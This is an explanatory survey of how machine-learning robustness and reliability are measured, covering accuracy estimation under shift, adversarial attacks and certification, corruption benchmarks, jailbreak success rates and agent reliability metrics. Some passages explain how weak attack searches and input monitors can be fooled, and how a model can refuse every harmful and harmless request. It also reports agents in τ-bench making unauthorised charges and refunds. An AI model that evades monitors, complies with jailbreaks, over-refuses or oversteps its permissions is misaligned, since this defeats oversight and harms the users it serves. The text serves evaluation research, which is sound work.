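Such estimates are least reliable where worst-group accuracy matters most. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested whether existing methods ranked models in the right order. The methods failed on datasets such as Waterbirds, where the groups come from a strong but misleading link between an attribute and the label. On the seven tested groups without such a link, five of the methods mostly worked, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. A model that relies on a shortcut is typically confident even when the shortcut misleads it, so its confidence can't be used to detect the error.

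No method can estimate a model's accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. For example, two hospitals could have identical X-rays but different rules for diagnosing pneumonia, so that a detector is right on 82% of cases at one and 60% at the other. Any method that uses only the images and the detector's output must give the same estimate for both, and even the best compromise, 71%, is 11 points off at each. Garg and colleagues prove that finding the accuracy without labels is in general as hard as finding the best possible model. Every method therefore assumes something about the kind of change that occurred, whether or not its developers state the assumption.

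Labelling a few examples often improves an accuracy estimate more than using a better formula. If doctors at the second hospital labelled 100 randomly chosen X-rays, the estimated accuracy would differ from the true 82% by about 3 points on average. This is half the error of the difference-of-confidences estimate, and the method needs no assumption about the shift. Estimates without labels are more useful for monitoring between such checks, for example when the final diagnosis arrives only weeks later.

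### Calibration and coverage after a shift

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) cites earlier studies that found neural networks are often badly calibrated, especially on shifted data. The detector follows this pattern. Its ECE rises from 0.05 at its home hospital to at least 0.11 at the second hospital, where its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.11. If its average confidence is 0.93 on both scanners, it overstates its accuracy by 3 points on the first and by 30 on the second. A radiologist who learned at the home hospital how far to discount the detector's confidence would be badly misled on the second scanner.

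Split conformal prediction also loses its guarantee at the second hospital. The shadow model uses a margin of 6 mm for 90% coverage. If its errors follow a bell curve and are typically 50% larger at the second hospital, coverage there falls to about 73%. If they are twice as large, it falls to about 59%. The margin stays at 6 mm, so only cases with known diameters would reveal the problem.

The second hospital can restore average coverage to 90% by recalibrating on its own cases. With 99 labelled X-rays and errors 50% larger, the margin would grow from 6 mm to about 9 mm, but the model's estimates would be no more accurate. To get 90% coverage on each scanner, the hospital would have to calibrate the margin separately for each one, and do so again whenever it replaces a scanner.

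## Robustness to the worst small change

The second hospital's X-rays differed from the training data because its scanners and patients were different. In the strictest test of robustness, the tester takes an X-ray and looks for the most damaging change to it within a set limit.

An adversarial change is a permitted change that makes the model's answer wrong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of cases that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

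The permitted distance is the limit on the size of the change. Researchers mostly use one of two kinds:

- The maximum distance (ℓ∞) limits the change to each pixel value separately. A limit of 8/255 allows every value to move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range.
- The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A limit of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, would allow one value to move by half the range if all the others stayed the same.

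Neither limit includes the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, far above the limit of 0.5.

### The smallest decisive change

For a linear classifier, the smallest change that alters the answer takes one line to calculate. Suppose a model adds up two features with weights of 3 and 4, answers "pneumonia" if the total score is above zero, and gives a patient a score of 2. Then

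Smallest Euclidean distance = score / √(3² + 4²) = 2/5 = 0.4

The shortest route is to lower the first feature by 0.24 and the second by 0.32, which reduces the score by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. If the limit applies to each feature separately, lowering both by 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29, is enough.

Images are more vulnerable because they have many features. For example, a linear model might take 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and again give a score of 2. Moving every pixel by 0.02 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, although 0.02 is only about five brightness steps. If each pixel moved by 0.02 in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by 0.02. A model can therefore be very sensitive to a chosen change but barely affected by random noise of the same size.

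A deep network has no single set of slopes, because its response to a pixel depends on the values of the others. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so testers usually have to settle for bounds. A case is not robust if a search finds a harmful change, but the search can miss one that exists, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of cases with a proof that no harmful change exists is a lower bound.

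For example, the detector might classify 900 of 1,000 test X-rays correctly. If a search finds harmful changes for 500 of those 900, and a proof rules them out for another 250, robust accuracy lies between 25% and 40%, with 150 X-rays undecided.

### Weak searches and AutoAttack

A poor search for the worst change makes a model look more robust than it is. The most popular search method in 2020 was projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's error, changes the image to increase the error, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats.

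Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons why PGD fails. One is a fixed step size, which often leaves the search stuck after a few steps. The other is cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, whose slope shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's internal scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but the computer may then round the confidence to exactly 1 and the slopes to exactly 0, leaving the search with no direction to follow, which is a form of gradient masking. On one published model, Croce and Hein found that nearly all the slopes were zero, and that dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

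The choice of error measure mattered for ordinary models too. Croce and Hein kept the same improved version of PGD but replaced cross-entropy with a measure unaffected by such rescaling, and average robust accuracy over 43 models fell from 54.0% to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four searches in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest harmful change, and the fourth tries changes without using slopes. Testers don't have to choose any settings. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test.

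RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It excludes models with features, such as zero slopes or random elements, that defeat standard searches without necessarily making the model robust. It also shows any lower robust accuracy found by another search. A late 2020 version listed an ordinary model with 94.78% accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and three published defences with robust accuracy below 0.3%.

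Standard settings make the results fairly repeatable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a differently designed search, BETA, matched AutoAttack's results on leading models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images to save computing time and got values only about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. But developers can tailor their defences to a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites an earlier checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks, which are searches that testers design for the particular defence.

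### Current values and their cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the best accuracy of any model, robust or not, on the same images.

| Images and permitted distance | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
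| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. All four leaders use the modification from *MeanSparse* (2024), which developers add to a network after training. *MeanSparse* also reports gains under a 50-step PGD search, but this adds little evidence because AutoAttack already contains stronger versions of PGD. The robust accuracies are upper bounds, and a search designed for MeanSparse might lower them.

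Robustness usually lowers ordinary accuracy, because developers achieve it mainly through adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images. The last column overstates this loss, since the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare the same architecture with and without adversarial training, ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the category.

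Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a user can choose between the two models in the first row, and the ordinary one gets every attacked image wrong. The robust model loses 5.9 points on normal images and gains 75.28 points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is the better choice only if more than about 7% of the images are attacked, because below that share it makes more errors.

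### Formal verification

Formal verification treats the trained network as a set of equations and tries to prove that no permitted change alters the answer. A simple method calculates the range of values each part of the network can take. In the model with weights of 3 and 4, a change of up to 0.2 in each feature can lower the score by at most 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4. The score stays at 0.6 or above, so the answer cannot change.

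In a deep network, these ranges become too wide as the method passes them from layer to layer. Suppose two units output the same value, between −0.2 and 0.2, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges gets −0.4 to 0.4 because it does not record that the two values are equal. After many layers, the proof may fail for an image whose classification no permitted change could alter. According to Croce and colleagues, lower bounds from proofs often greatly underestimate robustness, especially if the developers did not train the model with the proof in mind.

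Exact methods avoid the slack by working through cases separately. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for any one combination. If a permitted change could switch 20 units, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 units there are about 10³⁰. Software can rule out many combinations at once, but the worst-case effort still grows exponentially. Croce and colleagues left lower bounds out of RobustBench and considered exact methods impractical for large networks.

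### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for much larger models. Cohen and colleagues proved the version now in common use in 2019:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Run the model on all the copies. The most frequent answer becomes the answer of the "smoothed" model.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of this answer under noise, usually with 99.9% confidence.
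4. If p is above 0.5, calculate the certified radius, the Euclidean distance within which the answer cannot change:

Certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the same probit transform that made the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy closer to linear. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a bound of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

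The formula works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A shift of distance r can lower the probability of the top answer from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In this example, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 61%, and a shift of 0.64 leaves at least 50%, where another answer could be equally likely. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that a version of the formula that also uses the runner-up's probability can certify answers with p below 0.5, which helps when there are many classes.

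A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray, it allows each pixel to change by about 0.7 of a brightness step. More noise increases the radius only up to a point, because the noise eventually hides the image details the model needs. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average radius began to fall once σ passed a value between 0.5 and 1.

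The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. A hospital that wants it has to run the network many times for each patient and accept any loss of accuracy caused by the noise. The guarantee covers only the stability of a prediction, so a wrong diagnosis can have a large certified radius.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

Researchers often summarise a smoothed model by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless model can do well on this score. The paper compares two models at a noise level of 1, on data split evenly between two classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time and noise never affects it. The other gives the right answer for 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

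| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Right for 90% of copies of every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant model wins with 50 copies, loses with 100 and wins again with 200 or more. As the number of copies grows, its bound p approaches 1 and its radius grows without limit. The score therefore fails on validity, and also on repeatability because different defensible numbers of copies give different rankings.

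Under the same formula, progress on easy images raises the average radius far more than progress on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones, and achieved the best average radius yet on CIFAR-10. They also found that earlier training methods that had improved the average radius did worse on hard images than simple training with noise.

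They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p instead. A buyer with a particular limit can use certified accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right with a certified radius of at least that limit. The constant model's certified accuracy cannot exceed 50% at any limit above zero.

### CLEVER and the Fisher information

Some indicators estimate robustness without a search or a proof. The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the calculation for the linear classifier, where the smallest decisive distance was the score divided by the slope, 2/5. For a deep network, CLEVER samples many points around the image, records the steepest slopes and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby. It then divides the top answer's lead over its rival by this slope to get an estimated safe distance.

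CLEVER's estimate would be a true lower bound on the safe distance if the estimated slope were never too small. Goodfellow showed in the same year that gradient masking can make it too small. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before using it. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. All the sampled slopes are zero, so the estimated safe distance is infinite, even if a tiny change would push the output over the next jump. A weak search fails in the same situation, but any distance it finds is still a valid upper bound, whereas CLEVER's estimate is no longer a valid lower bound.

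PTB described its own statistical alternatives to the existing robustness criteria as very promising. Two of its researchers, Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, proposed a way to detect altered images. The Fisher information measures how strongly the model's probabilities for an input would respond to small changes in the weights. A high value suggests that the input doesn't fit what the network has learned. The full measure is a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to calculate, so they use summaries such as the sum of its diagonal:

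Trace = Σ pᶜ × (squared length of the slope of ln pᶜ with respect to the weights), summed over the classes c

Martin and Elster altered images with a standard method and checked whether their measures were higher for the altered images than for the originals.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.92 to 0.94 |
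| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Fruit (Fruits-360) | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.82 to 0.86 |

Detection was good for simple digits and moderate for photographs. The figures measure how well a monitor could flag suspicious inputs, like the scores for unusual inputs in error detection, and are not robust accuracies. The attack was not designed to evade the monitor. For example, in a two-class model with one weight and an input of 1, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. An input that led such a model to a confident wrong answer would therefore look harmless. A deep network is more complicated, but a fair test would let the attacker try to keep the Fisher information low.

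### Whether tiny pixel changes matter to the user

Robust accuracy is meant to count only changes that leave the right answer intact. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested this assumption with a model that had reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the model got wrong, so some of the permitted changes had evidently made the object unrecognisable. Part of the model's shortfall from 100% is therefore a fault of the test, and 100% is the wrong target on this benchmark.

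For a user, it matters more whether anyone would make such a change. Suppose a clinic earns more if an insurer's model classifies an X-ray as showing pneumonia. The clinic controls the image file, but it has to keep the change small because a doctor at the insurer may look at the image. Robust accuracy is relevant to this insurer, although RobustBench assumes the attacker knows the whole model, and the clinic may not. If no doctor looks, the clinic can alter the image as much as it likes or send another patient's X-ray, and robustness within 8/255 gives no protection.

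A radiologist whose images come straight from the hospital's own scanner is more likely to encounter faults than attacks. An exposure error that brightens the whole image by 5% changes every pixel by about 13 steps, well outside the usual limit, yet the detector may still work well. A proof would cover any fault within the limit, but shifting or blurring an image often changes pixels by more than the limit allows. A low robust accuracy is also of little use to her, because the worst change may be one that no scanner would produce, as in the model with 10,000 pixels. The failure probability under random changes is closer to what she needs.

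Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary for the insurer, but for the radiologist, a model with better ordinary accuracy and poor robust accuracy may well be the safer choice.

### Attack success rate for language models

Text has no natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit, because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. For language models, testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. With agents, success may instead mean that the agent carries out an action its user did not want. The rate depends on which attacks the tester tried, so a model with a low rate may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

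The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary between runs. If an attacker needs only one success, the relevant figure is the share of requests that succeed at least once. Two models with the same rate on a single attempt can differ enormously after more:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance each time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

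A single-attempt rate therefore can't be converted into a rate for a persistent attacker. Testers have to repeat the attempts and report the number.

Testers also need a way to judge whether the model complied. A program that looks for refusal phrases will count a vague or useless answer as a success, while a stricter judge will count only answers that would help the attacker. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low success rate. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 1,000 requests, and the judge correctly flags 18 of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The judge then reports 67 successes, or 6.7% instead of 2%. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, 100 attempts per request would give a model that never complied a reported success rate of 63%. Having people check the flagged answers can reduce the problem.

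A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so reports of this rate also need to state how often the model refuses harmless requests.

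## Robustness to ordinary disturbance and repeated runs

A radiologist mainly needs to know how often the detector goes wrong under disturbances that occur in practice, rather than under the worst possible change. Users of language models and agents also need to know how often a request that has succeeded will fail when they repeat it.

### Corruption error

The standard test for images comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, contains ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. For each kind of change,

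Corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates / sum of a reference model's five error rates

The reference model is AlexNet, an early image classifier. Dividing by its errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds of corruption.

Suppose a tester adds grain to the 1,000 test X-rays and runs both the pneumonia detector and an older reference model on them:

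| Error rate | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 24% | 32% | 100 |
| Reference | 16% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 200 |

The detector's corruption error is 100/200, or 50%. (The reference does worse than guessing at severity 5, which can happen if a model starts to answer "pneumonia" for nearly everyone.)

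The detector was also better on clean images, so the 50% mixes general accuracy with resistance to grain. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error at every severity:

Relative corruption error = (100 − 5 × 10) / (200 − 5 × 16) = 50/120, or about 42%

Grain raises the detector's error rate by 10 percentage points on average and the reference's by 24, a ratio of 42%. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula for this ratio without brackets, so a reader could subtract the clean error only once and get 49%. *DFM-X* (2023) includes the brackets that give 42%.

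The two versions can support opposite conclusions. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it made fewer errors on altered photographs than AlexNet did. But its relative mean corruption error was 105.0%, because its error rate was much lower on unaltered photographs and rose slightly more when they were altered. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two generations of networks.

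However, the relative version penalises accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. Suppose the grain became so heavy that both models answered "pneumonia" for every patient, and 60% of the patients were healthy. Both error rates would be 60%, a rise of 50 percentage points for the detector and 44 for the reference. The detector's relative error would be 114% (50/44), even though its error rate was never higher than the reference's.

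### What the choice of corruptions and reference decides

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" as the reference. But the reference determines how much each kind of change counts, and this can reverse a ranking:

| | Error with blur | Error with noise | Plain average | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Model A | 10% | 60% | 35% | 62.5% |
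| Model B | 16% | 48% | 32% | 70% |

Model B makes fewer errors overall, but model A has the better mean corruption error. The reference model has a low error rate on blurred images, so each point of error on them counts four times as much as a point on noisy ones. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also reports the plain average, which avoids this problem. It notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, so published values may not be strictly comparable.

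The choice of corruptions matters even more for a hospital. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the ImageNet-C score, but they don't affect X-ray images. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over changes at roughly their real-world frequency, but the benchmark weights all 15 corruptions equally. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists other collections, including one with low light, camera flash and video compression. A tester would do better to check the detector against exposure errors, grain and patient movement, at the severities and frequencies in the hospital's own records.

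Developers can also train a model on the same corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, and ask researchers who do it to say so, because the results then overstate the model's robustness to unfamiliar changes. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types.

A related indicator, the flip probability, can be measured without correct labels. The tester changes a photograph in tiny steps and counts how often the model's answer changes from one step to the next. When photographs gradually changed in size, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps. A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect flip probability of zero, so the figure means little without the model's accuracy.

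Robustness to ordinary changes can differ from robustness to the worst change. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence against adversarial changes after other researchers had broken it, and found that it still reduced the average flip probability by 41% on a set of small photographs.

### Failure probability and rare failures

Probabilistic robustness describes how likely a model is to fail when changes occur at random. The tester chooses a distribution of changes, such as exposure errors that follow a bell curve, draws many changes from it and counts the wrong answers:

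Failure probability = failures / trials

Applying 1,000 random changes to one patient's X-ray measures how stable the detector's answer is for that patient, while applying one random change to each of 1,000 patients' X-rays measures how often the detector fails across patients.

If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 0.3%. This is because, for a failure probability p, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a run with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. At a hospital that takes 20,000 X-rays a year, a failure probability of 0.3% would still mean about 60 failures a year.

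The limit assumes independent trials and the same mix of disturbances as in actual use, and it applies only to the version tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change.

Simple random trials become impractical for very rare failures. To support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous disturbances more often and then correcting the estimate for this.

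Suppose exposure errors have a standard deviation of 2%, and the detector fails only if an image is more than 10% too bright. It then fails on about one in 3.5 million images. To estimate this rate, the tester draws errors from a bell curve centred on 10%, so about half the trials fail. An error of exactly 10% is about 270,000 times as common in this sample as in normal use, so the tester counts a failure there as 1/270,000 of a failure. With 1,000 trials, the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 8% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need around 600 million trials for the same precision.

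The tester has to know roughly where the failures are. If the detector also fails on images that are 10% too dark, the true failure probability is twice as high, but the sample of bright images would almost certainly miss the failures on dark ones. Splitting methods need less prior knowledge, though they still require a measure of how close a case is to failing. They break a rare failure into stages, for example six stages that each have a one in ten chance of leading to the next, and estimate each chance separately.

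Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, an established engineering method that uses harsher conditions to provoke rare, severe failures. For AI, these might include altered requests or deliberately injected errors. This is a good way to find faults, but testers who want a failure rate for normal use also need to know how much rarer these conditions are in normal use than in the test.

### Rewordings and formats

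For a language model, ordinary disturbance includes changes in how a question is worded. A tester writes several versions of each question with the same meaning and measures the spread in accuracy. If five versions give 84%, 81%, 80%, 78% and 72%, the average is 79% and the range is 12 points. The range tends to grow with the number of versions, so reports should state how many the tester tried. Some of the spread may come from variation between runs, which the tester can estimate by repeating one version five times.

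A model can have the same accuracy with two wordings of a prompt but get many different questions right. Suppose it answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly with one wording, and questions 21 to 100 with the other. Its accuracy is 80% with each, so the spread in accuracy is zero, but it answers only 60 questions correctly with both.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the effect of rewording on 15 models working as agents. They used two benchmarks: τ-bench, in which the agent serves simulated airline customers, and GAIA, whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate real users, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. The score is

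Prompt robustness = accuracy with rewordings / accuracy with the original wording, capped at 1

Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer request in τ-bench leaves few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different search. The newest models were generally somewhat better.

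The rewordings are not always equally difficult. In one example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while a rewording asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps. The cap also hides improvements, so random variation can only lower a robust model's score. With 26 tasks in the τ-bench set, one task that changes from always solved to never solved lowers accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

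Format changes had much less effect. When Rabanser and colleagues changed the date formats, field names and structure of the data that the tools returned, most models scored close to 1.

### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 metrics, including rewording and format. They took the four groups in the table from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

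| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer length |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost or time divided by its average |
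| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
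| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity, over the tasks with a violation |

Outcome consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that succeeds with a probability of 0.9 on every task has a consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1, because each task contributes 1 to the average.

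| | Average success | Outcome consistency | Success in at least one of eight runs | Success in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 90% | 0.64 | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |

Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 90%. The first has a 90% chance of succeeding at any task on each run, while the second always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest. If runs are independent, the first agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding at a task in all eight runs. Someone who can check the results and keep the best of eight runs would prefer the first agent. A company that lets an agent handle refunds unattended would probably prefer the second, because the company can find out which tasks the agent fails and give them to a person.

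The formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, so an agent whose true success probability is 0.5 on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with a probability of 0.9 would score about 0.71. Because the overstatement depends on the number of runs, scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. An earlier version of their paper stated the calculation incorrectly, which is a reason to use the revised version.

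The two action metrics compare which actions an agent chooses in each run and the order in which it takes them. If the agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next, it scores 1 for choice because the actions are the same. It scores 0.5 for order because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes across four actions.

The fault-tolerance test selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the published pseudocode, however, the test program itself retries each of these calls up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the real program works this way, the agent encounters a fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). That could partly explain why most models had nearly perfect scores.

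The safety metrics rely on GPT-4o to rate each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, but the metric counts these scores as medium and gives them half the maximum weight. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the worst harm in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, higher than the 0.975 for an agent that causes minor harm (weight 0.25) in 10% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the combined safety score can hide them too.

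### How reliable the agents were

The models tested were released between early 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

- Outcome consistency was low for all models, even though the testers removed deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Agents chose similar actions in each run but often in a different order, and their costs varied widely on GAIA.
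- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially the Claude models. On GAIA, their ability to tell which tasks they had failed did not improve, and in some recent models it got worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The formula may be another reason, because it gives consistent failure a high score. An agent's consistency falls from 1 to 0 if it improves from solving no tasks to solving each one half the time.

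The metrics are less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues claim. The predictability part of the overall score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it tends to rise with accuracy even if the agent's confidence never helps to find an error. The small rise in overall reliability could combine gains and losses that both come automatically with accuracy, so the separate metrics are more informative than the total.

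Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Wrong reference answers affect predictability because an agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when the solution is marked wrong.

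### The success threshold in METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the best-known indicator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long human experts take on each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent works on it.

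The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the measured time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

The two values also determine the rest of the curve, which is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve to stricter thresholds would give a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%, but at 99% the curve is far from the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

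In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% threshold does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies to a similar question that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher thresholds. But equal growth rates keep the ratio between the horizons constant. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is almost 11 times the 80% horizon, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. At the original paper's long-term rate of one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would take two years to reach today's 50% value, though growth may have sped up since 2024.

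In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. In March, METR (2026) examined its modelling assumptions and judged that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. Even a 50% increase would raise the 27-minute horizon to only about 40 minutes.

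Newer models have longer 50% horizons, but METR can no longer measure them precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin from 5 to 66 hours. The margin is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus points out that the same tasks are still hard enough to measure performance at 80% or 95% success rates, so a stricter threshold would also keep the indicator useful for longer.

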